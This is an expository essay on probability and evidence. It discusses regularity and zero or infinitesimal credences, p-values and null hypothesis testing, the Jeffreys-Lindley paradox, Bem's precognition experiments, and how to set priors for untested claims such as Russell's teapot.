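Regularity has a more serious problem when there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose that a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a square board, and that an exact vertical line divides the board in half. The dart has a 1 in 100 chance of landing in a strip around the line a hundredth as wide as the board, and a one in a million chance of landing in a strip a millionth as wide. The line lies inside every such strip, so its probability is below every positive fraction, and the only ordinary number it can be is 0. The same reasoning gives every vertical line a probability of 0, yet the centre of the dart has to land on one of them.

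Credences in rival outcomes can't add up to more than 1, so at most 100 outcomes can each have a credence of 1/100 or more, at most a million can each have one in a million or more, and so on. Going through the fractions in turn, one could put every outcome that has a credence above 0 into a numbered list. Cantor proved that no such list can hold all the points on a line, so if each point is a possible outcome, some must have a credence of 0. O'Neill (2014) notes in *An Exposition of Possibility and Probability* that a person can avoid zeros when a list can hold all the possibilities. She could give the first possibility 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on for ever, for a total of 1, but she couldn't give every possibility on an endless list the same credence.

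In Easwaran's example, a physicist knows a constant of nature only approximately. She can divide the remaining range into a thousand or a billion intervals that she thinks are about equally likely, so her credence that the constant has one exact value must be below every positive fraction, even though that value may be the true one.

Lewis and Skyrms replied that such credences are infinitesimal, which means greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. In the 1960s the mathematician Abraham Robinson had shown that numbers like this can be added to ordinary arithmetic without contradiction. The proof introduces a new number, c, with the rules that c is above 0, below 1/2, below 1/3, and so on. A small enough fraction satisfies any finite selection of these rules, and by a theorem of logic, if every finite selection can hold alongside the truths of arithmetic, all the rules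 can hold at once. The enlarged system, the hyperreal numbers, contains c, half of c, c squared, and 1/c, which is infinitely large.

Brickhill and Horsten's *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2018) describes how to build credences out of hyperreal numbers. In a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number, ticket 7's share of any finite batch that includes it is 1 divided by the size of the batch. As the batches grow, the ordinary limit of these shares is 0, but the hyperreal limit is a positive infinitesimal. The construction depends on a rule for which collections of batches count, and more than one rule is possible.

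### An endless run of heads

In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that infinitesimals cannot save regularity. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let p be the probability that every toss lands heads, and q the probability that every toss from toss 2 onwards lands heads. For every toss to land heads, toss 1 must land heads, which has a probability of 1/2, and so must all the later tosses. So p is half of q.

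If someone starts tossing a second fair coin one second after the first, the probability that it always lands heads should be p, since it differs from the first coin only in when it starts. It should also be q, since its tosses happen at the same times as the first coin's tosses from toss 2 onwards. So p equals q. But p is also half of q, and only 0 equals half of itself. Infinitesimals obey the same arithmetic, so p cannot be an infinitesimal either.

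Defenders of regularity deny that p equals q. A run from toss 1 fixes the result of every toss, while a run from toss 2 leaves toss 1 open and so includes two complete sequences, one of which begins with tails. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, concludes that we can keep regularity if we use infinitesimals, and that we should give up the assumption that moving a pattern one toss along never changes its probability. Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and Non-Archimedean Approaches to Uniform Processes*, add that "infinitely many tosses" need not mean one toss for each whole number. If there are H tosses, with H infinitely large, only H − 1 remain after the first. Then p is 1/2ᴴ, q is twice as large, and the contradiction disappears.

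*More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* gives an example that doesn't need an endless series of events. A line runs from the centre of a round dartboard to its edge, another lies one radian (about 57 degrees) further round, and so on for ever. No two of these spokes coincide, because no whole number of radians adds up to a whole number of full turns. Rotating the whole set by one radian moves each spoke to where the next one was, so the rotated set is the original set without its first spoke. A regular person gives hitting the first spoke a credence above 0, so she must think the dart more likely to land in the original set than in the rotated one, however carelessly somebody throws it and however little she knows about which way up the board is hanging.

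Bottazzi and Katz accept that regularity has this drawback. They deny that the probabilities for a fair spinner, a pointer that can stop at any angle, must stay the same under every rotation, and they think one may give up that symmetry to keep regularity. They also show that no selection of the usual requirements determines one correct set of probabilities, with or without infinitesimals. If so, intuitions about the physical process cannot settle the dispute. Still, someone who has no idea how the board is hung seems to have every reason to be indifferent to its rotation, and it is odd for a principle of rationality to forbid that.

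Hájek compares the dispute over regularity to an arms race. Critics describe so many possibilities that the real numbers can't give each one a positive credence, and defenders respond by adding infinitesimals. The critics then imagine a dart thrown at a line that contains infinitesimal distances, so that each point needs a credence smaller than any available infinitesimal. Alexander Pruss proved that the critics can do this to any given number system, because if there are more possibilities than numbers to give them, some possibility has to get 0. Defenders could pick a larger number system for every new problem, but Hájek objects that probability theory would then not settle what kind of number a probability is.

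### Why infinitesimals may be too fine

Easwaran thinks infinitesimals are too finely divided to be anyone's credences. Suppose someone proposes a particular infinitesimal as the probability of the endless run of heads. There is always an infinitely large number N for which 1/2ᴺ is larger than that infinitesimal. A coin that lands heads on its first N tosses has landed heads on every ordinary toss, so the endless run must be at least as probable as 1/2ᴺ, and the proposed infinitesimal is too small. The same is true of any other infinitesimal, while every ordinary fraction is too large.

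He also argues that nothing about a person's brain could give her one infinitesimal credence instead of another. Physics describes brains with ordinary numbers. Mathematicians need the axiom of choice to show that any function leads from ordinary numbers to infinitesimals, and that axiom lets them assume a selection exists without saying how to make it. Easwaran grants that one could avoid this conclusion by rejecting the argument's assumptions about physics or the mind, but he thinks a principle about credences is a poor reason to do so.

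His alternative is to allow credences of 0 and keep a separate record of which possibilities the person recognises. She gives credence 0 both to the dart's hitting the exact line and to a contradiction, but she thinks the dart could land on the line, whereas there is no possibility in which a contradiction is true. He suspects that most support for regularity comes from a simple worry that a person is surely more confident of something possible than of something impossible. On his account, she is more confident of it, but her credences do not have to reflect the difference.

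Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, raises a problem for accounts of this kind. Suppose an account says that credences are ordinary numbers, that which of two claims a person is more confident in depends only on those numbers and the relations between sets of possibilities, and that a higher conditional credence always goes with more confidence. Thong proves that such an account must rule out at least one of two particular ways of ranking the events in a lottery over the whole numbers, although a rational person could plausibly use either.

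Decision theory creates problems for both sides. Suppose a friend offers you a million dollars if a dart lands on the exact midpoint of a line, and nothing otherwise. Bayesian decision theory values an offer by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results, so it values this one at 0, the same as no offer. Hájek thinks you should obviously take the offer, since you might win and cannot lose, and that the theory needs repair.

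Regularity would solve that problem, but Hájek has also argued that regularity conflicts with the Bayesian account of rational action. Infinite stakes are one source of conflict. If every possible claim gets a credence above 0, so does a stranger's threat to inflict infinite suffering on you unless you hand over $10,000. Any ordinary credence above 0 makes the expected loss infinite, which outweighs the $10,000. DragonGod would give the threat a credence of 0. One could equally keep the credence above 0 and deny that any loss is infinite.

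### Where a refuted claim belongs

The debate leaves four positions at or near a credence of 0, and evidence affects them differently. In the table, "ordinary evidence" is evidence that the person gave an ordinary credence above 0 before it arrived.

| Status | Example | Credence | Can ordinary evidence make it probable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | The coin lands heads and does not land heads | 0 | No |
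| Possible with credence zero | The dart hits one exact line | 0 | No |
| Infinitesimal | The dart hits that line, for someone who uses hyperreal numbers | Above 0, below every fraction | No |
| Merely tiny | The Moon is made of cheese | Perhaps one in 10¹⁵ | Yes |

Conditionalizing on evidence with an ordinary fractional credence leaves an infinitesimal credence infinitesimal, because it divides by the credence in the evidence. Easwaran uses this against people who adopt infinitesimals to avoid stubbornness, because someone with an infinitesimal credence that the Moon is made of cheese would be as unmoved by Lindley's astronauts as someone with a credence of 0.

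Refuting a claim about the world makes its credence tiny but not zero, provided that it started with an ordinary credence. Fallible observations and reports have finite likelihood ratios, and no finite number of them can reduce an ordinary credence to 0 or an infinitesimal. Tang suggests that someone may be certain that she is having an experience of blackness while she is having it. She could then give credence 0 to the claim that she is not, but nobody can be certain in that way about what the Moon is made of.

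A claim that gives a quantity one exact value may have a credence of 0 whether or not it has been refuted. Accepted measurements contradict the claim that the Moon's average density is exactly 1 gram per cubic centimetre. But someone who had spread her credence smoothly over all the possible densities would have given that value a credence of 0 before anyone measured it, and would have given the true value 0 as well.

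Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, argues that scientists can handle the cases they meet in practice with ordinary numbers, by choosing probabilities that preserve "enough" regularity. One way to do this is to set aside some credence for a particular exact value. A physicist who suspects that electrical attraction falls off with exactly the square of the distance can give that exponent a credence of 0.5 and spread the rest over the others. Anyone who wants to give some credence to the hypothesis that a drug has exactly no effect has to do the same for an effect of zero.

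## The null hypothesis and what it says about probability

A null hypothesis is the hypothesis researchers try to reject with a statistical test, typically something like "this drug has exactly no effect." Textbooks tell researchers to assume the null until they have strong evidence against it, and people who want to treat every untested claim as false often appeal to this rule. Whether the rule supports their view depends on what a test measures and what "assume" means.

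### Fisher's tea test

In the 1920s Muriel Bristol told the statistician Ronald Fisher that she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher later described a test, reproduced in *A Puzzle of Sir Ronald A. Fisher*, in which a lady tastes eight cups in random order, four made each way, and has to sort them. The null hypothesis is that she is guessing. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so a guesser would sort them all correctly 1 time in 70.

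A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed, if the null is true. For a perfect score, it is 1/70, or about 0.014. If she finds only three of the four milk-first cups, the p-value is 17/70, or about 0.24, because 16 of the 70 possible choices get exactly three right and one gets all four right.

Many tests compare an estimate with the value the null gives. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. If chance errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, an estimate 1.96 standard errors from the null's value has a p-value of 0.05. *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) quotes Fisher calling this a convenient limit. Researchers still reject the null and call a result "significant" when the p-value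 is below 0.05.

Fisher did not think one significant result proved much. In 1926 he wrote that an experiment establishes a fact only if it "rarely fails to give this level of significance" (quoted in *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing*, 2023). He did not think a nonsignificant result proved the null either. According to *Milk, Tea, and Statistics*, he wrote in 1935 that the null is "never proved or established, but is possibly disproved".

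### Neyman and Pearson's rules of behaviour

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) doubted that any test based on probability could by itself give valuable evidence of whether a particular hypothesis is true. They looked instead for rules of behaviour that would seldom lead people wrong in the long run. Under such a rule, the investigator rejects the hypothesis if some measured quantity passes a limit, and otherwise accepts it.

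A test can go wrong by rejecting a true null or accepting a false one. The usual procedure is to fix the rate of wrong rejections, often at 5%, and then choose the test with the most power, which is the probability of rejecting the null when it is false. Neyman and Pearson compared balancing the two errors to deciding how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. The answer depends on whether it is worse to convict the innocent or to acquit the guilty, and they left the balance to the investigator. Accepting a hypothesis in this sense means acting on it, and the investigator may still have a low credence in it.

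### What a p-value leaves out

The p-value is the probability of the data given the null, but people often read it as the probability of the null given the data. Calculating the second from the first requires a prior and a rival hypothesis. In the tea-tasting experiment, suppose the rival is that the lady can always tell, which makes a perfect score certain. A perfect score has a p-value of 1/70, so the likelihood ratio is 70 in her favour. Someone whose credence that she was guessing started at 1/2 should lower it to about 0.014, which matches the p-value to three decimal places. Someone who started with a credence of only 1 in 1,000 that she had the ability should still be about 93% confident that she was guessing. *The Lady tasting tea*, a set of teaching notes, concludes from the p-value that she "certainly proved her claim", but neither person should accept that conclusion.

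Suppose researchers test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, using tests with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold. They can expect significant results for 80 of the drugs that work and 45 of the 900 that don't. So 36% of the drugs that pass are useless, even though only 5% of the useless drugs pass.

Failing to reject the null may not support it, because an insignificant result is evidence for the null only to the extent that the test had the power to reject it. If someone tosses a coin ten times to test whether it is fair, a test at the 5% level rejects fairness only if at least nine tosses land the same way. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time would avoid rejection about 95% of the time, and a fair coin about 98% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, so a failure to reject is almost no evidence that the coin is fair rather than biased in this way. With 1,000 tosses, the biased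 coin would avoid rejection less than once in 100,000 times, so a failure to reject would be overwhelming evidence for fairness over that bias.

Rejecting a null doesn't refute it, as the OPERA team's neutrinos showed. Wagenmakers and Ly give a more extreme example, based on one by the statistician I. J. Good. A bag contains two balls, each either white or black, and the null is that there is one of each. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back, and repeats this until she has drawn black 100 times and white once. The p-value is about one in 10²⁸. But she has drawn both black and white, so the bag must contain one of each, and the null must be true. In practice she should suspect that the draws weren't random or that somebody misread a ball, but that is no reason to prefer the hypothesis that both balls are black or the hypothesis that both are white.

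### Three meanings of "assume the null"

A person who assumes the null may be adopting it for a calculation, demanding evidence from whoever denies it, or believing it.

A null hypothesis only has to let researchers calculate how probable a result would be if the hypothesis were true. Guessing is a convenient null because it gives the lady a probability of exactly 1/70 of a perfect score, whereas nobody can calculate that probability if she has "some ability". Researchers can use a null they are sure is false, much as mathematicians assume the opposite of what they hope to prove.

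The demand for evidence is usually called the burden of proof. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury) describes the common idea that one party must prove its claim or the opposing view wins by default. *Confirming the Null* (Dale 2023) quotes a textbook that likens a hypothesis test to a criminal trial, where the court presumes innocence until there is strong evidence of guilt. The comparison is good, but it doesn't support a high credence in the null. A juror with a credence of 0.8 in the defendant's guilt should vote to acquit while keeping her credence at 0.8.

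The test also can't settle who carries the burden of proof. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, distinguish two reasons for placing it on one side. One is that some mistakes do more harm than others. If people suspect that a food additive is harmful, a regulator may ask the manufacturer to show that it is safe, even though "no harm" is the null a statistician would normally test. The other is that some claims have a lower prior probability than others, which is why they put the burden on people who say aliens are visiting Earth.

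Pigliucci and Boudry reject the popular rule that the burden of proof falls on whoever makes the "positive" claim. Anyone can reword a positive claim as a negative one, and historians no longer have to prove to each new denier that the Nazis used poison gas in the camps. Failing to meet the burden of proof also doesn't settle how probable a claim is. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi wrote in 1987 that a true sceptic calls such a claim "not proved rather than disproved" (quoted in Figs in Wintertime's *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?*).

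The neurologist Steven Novella comes closer to saying that we should believe the null. In Science-Based Medicine, he writes that scientists assume a new hypothesis is wrong until it meets a sufficient standard of evidence, and that after more than a century of failed research on homeopathy, its null is confirmed for practical purposes. A very low credence in homeopathy is right, but the reasons are that it conflicts with what chemists know about water and that good trials should have found an effect if there was one. The first reason supports a low prior and the second gives a likelihood ratio, and neither depends on which hypothesis someone labels the null. Dale points out that calling a hypothesis the null gives nobody a reason to believe it, since researchers often use "no difference" as the null for groups they already expect to differ.

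Calling "Russell's teapot does not exist" the null hypothesis also provides no evidence for it. Without a search there are no data, so there is no p-value and the claim has not been tested.

The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten blames the same mistake for the misleading phrase "no evidence". An investigator who starts from the null and finds nothing surprising may say there is "no evidence" for anything else, and take that to mean everything else is false. No study has ever shown that Henry VIII had a spleen, yet everyone is right to be sure that he did. The blogger recommends saying "no evidence either way" when nobody has studied the question. When experts think a treatment doesn't work, he wants journalists to report that they think so.

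### Will the Sun always rise?

An ordinary way of choosing priors gives many null hypotheses a credence of exactly 0. The best-known example is Pierre-Simon Laplace's calculation about the sunrise. Suppose that in the long run the Sun rises on some fixed proportion of days, and that someone who knows nothing about this proportion spreads her credence evenly from 0 to 1. After n sunrises in a row, her credence in a sunrise tomorrow should be (n + 1)/(n + 2). Lee (2020), in *Resolving the induction problem*, calculates this for 6,000 years, or 2,190,000 sunrises, and gets 0.9999995.

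Her credence that the Sun will rise on every one of the next m days is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). This is just over 1/2 for another 6,000 years, about 1 in 1,000 for another six million years, and 0 for every day for ever. A sunrise every day for ever requires the proportion to be exactly 1, and an even spread gives every exact value a credence of 0, which no number of sunrises can raise. The philosopher C. D. Broad drew attention to this kind of result in 1918. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys called it preposterous, because it would mean that we could never be reasonably sure that apple trees would always bear apples.

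Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch proposed giving the general law its own prior probability, which statisticians call a lump. Suppose the lump on "the Sun always rises" is 1/2 and the other half is spread evenly as before. If the law is true, n sunrises in a row are certain, while under the even spread their probability is 1/(n + 1). The likelihood ratio is therefore n + 1, and the law's posterior probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is 2/3 after one sunrise and 3/4 after two, and it approaches 1 as n grows.

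The lump can be much smaller than 1/2. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) recount in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1932 that any lump above 0 will grow towards 1 if no exception ever occurs. A lump of one in a million would reach about 0.69 after 2,190,000 sunrises. These calculations ignore everything else we know about the Sun, including that it will eventually run out of fuel.

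Lee proposes to do without a lump of prior probability by deriving a degree of confidence from a p-value. His method gives complete confidence in the law after a single sunrise. It would also make it certain that a coin that had landed heads once would always land heads, so it is not a reliable way to set credences.

The null hypothesis in a drug trial also needs a nonzero prior probability to be a serious possibility, and there has to be a reason for assigning one.

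### Are effects ever exactly zero?

Many statisticians think there is hardly ever such a reason. John Tukey called it foolish to ask whether the effects of two treatments differ, because at some decimal place they almost always do. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) collects similar remarks. Joseph Kadane had looked for about fifteen years for a null hypothesis he might seriously believe, and had found only one, in a test of an astrologer.

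Cousins, a physicist, replies that his colleagues do believe some exact nulls, such as the hypothesis that the photon, the particle of light, has no mass. When physicists reported signs of a fifth force of nature, the Nobel laureate Philip Anderson suggested giving the hypothesis that no such force exists a prior probability such as 1/2 and spreading the rest over the force's possible strengths and ranges.

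Haldane gave an example in which biology justifies a large prior probability for the null hypothesis. A species of primrose has twelve pairs of chromosomes of about equal size, so two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes 11 times in 12. If they do, exactly half of the offspring should show a new combination of the two traits. If they share a chromosome, the proportion can be anything from 0 to a half. Haldane supposed that 160 out of 400 seedlings showed a new combination. The p-value for the null hypothesis of exactly half is below one in 10,000, but its posterior probability is as high as 0.028 because its prior probability was 11/12.

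For most questions about people and medicines there is no such frequency to count. But Cousins points out that the lump can stand for a narrow range around zero instead of a single point, provided the range is much narrower than the measurement error. The lump is then a credence that the effect is negligible. It suits a claim such as precognition, where there are strong reasons to expect no effect, much better than a comparison of two drugs that both work.

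### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

If we give the null hypothesis a positive prior probability, the same p-value can count against it in a small study and for it in a large one. Jeffreys worked this out in the 1930s, and Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957.

Suppose a researcher averages n measurements of an effect, and let the unit be the standard deviation of one measurement, which is the typical distance of a single measurement from the true value. The null is that the effect is exactly zero, with a prior of 1/2. The rival spreads the other half in a normal curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one unit. Let z be the number of standard errors between the average and zero. Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, gives the null's posterior as

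**1 ÷ (1 + L), where L = exp(z²n ÷ 2(n + 1)) ÷ √(n + 1)**

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and L is the likelihood ratio against the null. In the table, z is always 1.96, so the p-value is always 0.05.

| Measurements | Average effect observed | p-value | Posterior of the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 0.05 | 0.94 |

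The 5% rule rejects the null in all three studies, but with 10,000 measurements a person who started at 1/2 should be 94% confident that the null is true. The null predicts a result 1.96 standard errors from zero equally well in every study, while the rival predicts it less well as the study grows. The rival gives most of its probability to effects of a fair size, and with 10,000 measurements such an effect would almost certainly have produced an average much further from zero than 0.02. An average of 0.02 is therefore unlikely under the null, but even less likely under the rival.

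Wijayatunga uses the philosopher Jan Sprenger's example of a real experiment on whether people can influence a random machine by thought. Out of 104,490,000 trials, 52,263,471 were successes, a proportion of 0.5001768. The p-value for the null hypothesis, that the true proportion is exactly one half, is about 0.0003. If the alternative hypothesis spreads its probability evenly over all proportions from 0 to 1, the data favour the null by about 12 to 1.

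An obvious objection is that this result depends on how widely the rival spreads its probability, whereas the p-value doesn't. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) shows that changing the spread can flip which hypothesis the likelihood ratio favours. In the study with 100 measurements, a rival with a standard deviation of 0.2 would lower the null's probability to 0.32, whereas the wider rival raised it to 0.60. The statistician Maurice Bartlett suggested in 1957 that the rival should get narrower as the sample grows, reasoning that people collect large samples when they expect small effects. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) uses priors that are indifferent to the sample size, and the dependence on sample size disappears.

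Bartlett proposed letting the rival hypothesis shrink towards the null as the sample grows. Wagenmakers and Ly object that such a rival can never lose badly to the null, so no amount of data could strongly support the null. They add that people may collect large samples because they have the money or because online surveys are easy, not because they expect a small effect. It seems better to ask supporters of an effect how large they expect it to be before they see the data, and to let vague answers count against their hypothesis. Another remedy, in Neyman and Pearson's own terms, is to demand smaller p-values from larger studies.

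One can also ask how far a given p-value could lower the null's credence on the rival most favourable to rejection. With normal curves centred on zero, a p-value of 0.05 can never take the null from 1/2 to below 0.32. In 2001 the statisticians Thomas Sellke, M. J. Bayarri and James Berger found a simpler bound by working with the p-value itself. If the null is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If it is false, small ones should be more common. For a standard family of curves that lean towards small values in this way, the likelihood ratio against the null is at most

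**1 ÷ (−e × p × ln p)**

where ln is the natural logarithm. At p = 0.05 this is about 2.5, so a null that started at 1/2 keeps a credence of at least 0.29, nearly six times the p-value. At p = 0.01 it keeps at least 0.11. A rival that had predicted exactly the effect observed could do better, taking the null down to 0.13 at p = 0.05, but few people can name the exact effect in advance.

### Bem's experiments on precognition

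In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with over 1,000 participants, on whether people can sense future events. In one, 100 students guessed which of two curtains on a screen would have a picture behind it, and the computer chose the position at random only after each guess. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1% of the time, with a p-value of 0.01. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results.

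Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and three colleagues replied in the same journal. They first argued that precognition should have a very low prior probability because it conflicts with so much else that we know, including that casinos make money. For illustration, they suggested a credence of one in 10²⁰. Data that favoured precognition by 19 to 1 would raise this only to about 2 in 10¹⁹, so the null would remain practically certain.

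They also recalculated Bem's results with a lump of probability on zero effect and the rest spread widely over other effect sizes. Of ten tests, one gave substantial support to precognition, three gave substantial support to the null, and six hardly favoured either. Bem and two statisticians answered that this spread allowed for effects far larger than psychologists usually find. With a narrower spread, they put the combined likelihood ratio at over 13,000 in favour of precognition. The choice of spread greatly changed the strength of the evidence, but somebody who started by giving precognition a probability of one in 10²⁰ would have reached the same conclusion either way, since even the higher ratio would raise that probability to only about one in 10¹⁶.

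Even if that prior is too low, the statistical null was only that the students' success rate was 50%, which could be false without anyone having seen the future. Accidentally leaking information to the students, or trying several analyses and reporting the best, would also produce low p-values. These explanations have much higher prior probabilities than precognition, as deception did in Jaynes's discussion of Mrs Stewart. If they are right, careful repetitions should find no effect, and in 2012 three other psychologists reported repeating one of the experiments three times and finding none.

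### Showing that an effect is negligible

Researchers who want to support a null hypothesis can use an equivalence test, which tests a range of values instead of a single one. They decide beforehand which effects would be too small to matter, then test whether the true effect is among them. Dale describes the test using a confidence interval, a range of values produced by a method that captures the true value in, say, 95% of studies.

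Suppose doctors agree that a change in blood pressure of less than 2 units either way doesn't matter. If the interval for a drug's effect runs from −0.5 to 1.1, it lies inside that range and supports "no effect that matters". An interval from −3 to 4 is inconclusive because the study was too small. An interval from 0.3 to 1.5 excludes zero, so the ordinary test rejects the null, but it also lies inside the range, so the drug has a negligible effect. Dale proves that no such interval can support an exact value, because an interval has width and cannot fit inside a point.

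Credences behave similarly. If the prior in the study with 10,000 measurements has only the smooth spread, without the lump at zero, the credence that the effect is smaller than a tenth of a unit rises from about 0.08 to extremely close to 1, while the credence that it is exactly zero stays at 0.

Choosing the range is difficult. Wijayatunga suggests counting any proportion between 0.4995 and 0.5005 as one half, and the 99% interval for the random machine, from 0.50005 to 0.50030, falls inside it. That range would be sensible for somebody who wanted a fair coin, but a test of whether human thought affected the machine needs a far narrower one, and far better assurance that the machine itself was unbiased. The machine produced about 18,000 more successes than expected, and if human thought had caused even a few hundred of them, that would be among the most important discoveries in physics.

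## Claims that have not been or cannot be tested

Nobody has searched for Russell's teapot, so any credence a person gives it today is a prior. People usually suggest giving such claims 0, because nobody has shown that they are true, or 1/2, because nobody has shown that they are true or false. The first rule fails because it gives 0 to both the continuum hypothesis and its negation, whose probabilities must sum to 1. The second rule also leads to a contradiction.

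### Untested, untestable and meaningless

The teapot claim is untested but could be tested. A claim is untestable if a rival claim has all the same observable consequences. Isaac Newton believed in absolute space, a fixed background against which everything is either at rest or moving. His laws imply that a solar system moving through absolute space at a constant velocity looks, from the inside, exactly like one at rest. Every observation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between "at rest" and "moving at ten kilometres a second". Someone who starts out thinking rest is twice as probable as that motion should still think so whatever she observes.

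Only the ratio between the two credences is fixed, so both can fall if a third hypothesis does better, as they did when Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to give up absolute space. Descartes' demon is also untestable, since it could imitate any experience. But Huemer (2016) argues in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories* that a hypothesis can fit every experience and still be improbable.

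Some sentences make no claim that could be true or false. "Shut the window" is clearly one, and "oysters are nicer than olives" may be another, if it only expresses a taste. No credence is appropriate for such a sentence, not even 1/2, because that would imply that either the sentence or its negation is true. Someone unsure whether a sentence makes a claim can divide her credence, for example by giving 0.4 to its making no claim and the remaining 0.6 to its being true or false.

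A claim about the world can be meaningful even if no possible observation bears on it, so untestable claims still need credences. It is easy to understand what Newton meant by a solar system at rest, and he could have been right about absolute space even though nobody could have measured whether the solar system was drifting through it. In the 1930s philosophers such as A. J. Ayer held that such claims are meaningless, which would remove the need for credences in them.

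### Why "no evidence" does not mean 50%

Nobody has looked to see whether the object nearest to a given point in space beyond Mars is a teapot, a boot or a saucepan, so there is no direct evidence about any of these three claims. If each gets a credence of 1/2, the credences add up to 1.5, although at most one of the claims can be true. Someone who acted on these credences would pay $50 for a $100 ticket on each claim, spending $150 to get back at most $100.

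Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* nevertheless argues that someone with no knowledge should say 50%. Its example is an unfamiliar process whose results somebody has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without telling you which is which. Here 1/2 is right, because swapping the labels would change nothing you know. But anyone who understands the word "teapot" knows that people make teapots and mostly keep them in kitchens, so "teapot" is not an arbitrary label. The post agrees that people who object to 50% usually do so because they know quite a lot.

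### Two answers for one journey

The principle of indifference improves on the 50% rule by giving 1/3 each to three possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. But it is hard to choose which possibilities to treat equally.

Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009) discusses a driver, Sue, who covers 100 miles in between one and two hours. If we spread our credence evenly over the possible times, the probability that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. Spreading it evenly over her possible average speeds, from 50 to 100 miles an hour, gives 2/3 instead, because she took less than an hour and a half only if she averaged more than 66.7 miles an hour.

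Some ways of dividing the possibilities are plainly worse than others. If a stranger has a playing card in his pocket, the chance that it is the four of clubs seems to be 1/52. One could get 1/6 by giving equal probability to "a three", "a four" and "something else", then splitting the probability of a four equally between "club" and "not a club", but nobody is inclined to do this. For Sue's journey, however, dividing by time and dividing by speed both seem natural.

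Huemer's solution is to apply the principle to whatever explains the rest. Suppose someone draws a marble from a bag that may contain red, blue and green ones, and switches a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. We should give each colour 1/3, which gives the lamp a 1/3 chance of being on. We should not start with 1/2 for the lamp, because the marble's colour determines whether the lamp is on, not the reverse. Huemer likewise favours 2/3 for Sue's journey, because her speed determines how long it takes.

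But Sue may have had an appointment and chosen her speed to arrive on time, in which case the time explains the speed. There is a similar dispute about a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to two inches. The chance that a cube's side is under one inch is 1/2 if we spread credence evenly over lengths and 1/8 if we spread it evenly over volumes. In Fake Nous' *Here, I solve the problem of induction for you*, Huemer chooses 1/8, because the number of molecules determines a cube's size and is proportional to its volume. A reader replied that the manufacturer's intention to make cubes of a certain size is more basic than the molecules. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, also finds it unclear what the rule implies for a cube factory.

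When Huemer does not know which facts explain which, he first divides his credence among the competing explanations. If we give equal credence to the explanation that Sue chose her speed and the explanation that she chose her arrival time, we get a probability of 7/12. That is a reasonable answer, but it depends on which explanations we thought to list. The principle works best when we know a lot about how something came about, and with untested claims we often don't.

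### What can set a prior

One guide to the probability of an untested claim is how specific it is. A claim cannot be more probable than anything it entails, so "a blue china teapot orbits the Sun" is at most as probable as "a china teapot orbits the Sun". Each added detail multiplies the credence by the probability of that detail given the rest. We can rank two claims this way only when one entails the other, so we can't use it to decide whether an orbiting teapot is more probable than an orbiting boot.

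Simplicity is more controversial. If ten measurements lie on a straight line, infinitely many wavy curves also pass through all ten. The line and the curves predict the measurements equally well, so only the prior can favour the line. Part of the reason for favouring it is arithmetical. There are few simple curves and a great many complicated ones, and the credences can't add up to more than 1, so anyone who gives equally complicated curves equal credence must give each very complicated curve a tiny credence. This doesn't show that the simplest curve deserves the most credence. A person who put nearly all her credence in one peculiar curve would break no rule of probability.

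The record of similar claims is often the best guide. If one in ten drugs of some kind has turned out to work, an untested drug of that kind should start with a probability of about 0.1 of working. But the same drug may also belong to a group in which one in fifty works, and someone has to judge which group is the better comparison.

We can apply these guides to the teapot. Natural processes don't make china teapots, so a person would have had to send it. Nobody had put anything into orbit when Russell wrote in 1952, so the credence should have been extremely low. Rockets have since sent a few hundred craft beyond the Earth's orbit, and in 2018 one launched a sports car into an orbit round the Sun that crosses that of Mars. If we give each craft a one in 100 million chance of having secretly left a teapot in the right region, our credence should be a few in a million. The teapot's probability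 has gone up, even though nobody has looked for it, because we learned something about rockets and the people who launch them.

### The low-priors argument against agnosticism

Russell meant the teapot as a comparison with God. Paul Draper's *Atheism and Agnosticism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, criticizes the comparison but offers a better argument that weak evidence need not lead to agnosticism. A claim with a very low prior stays very improbable if the evidence is ambiguous or missing.

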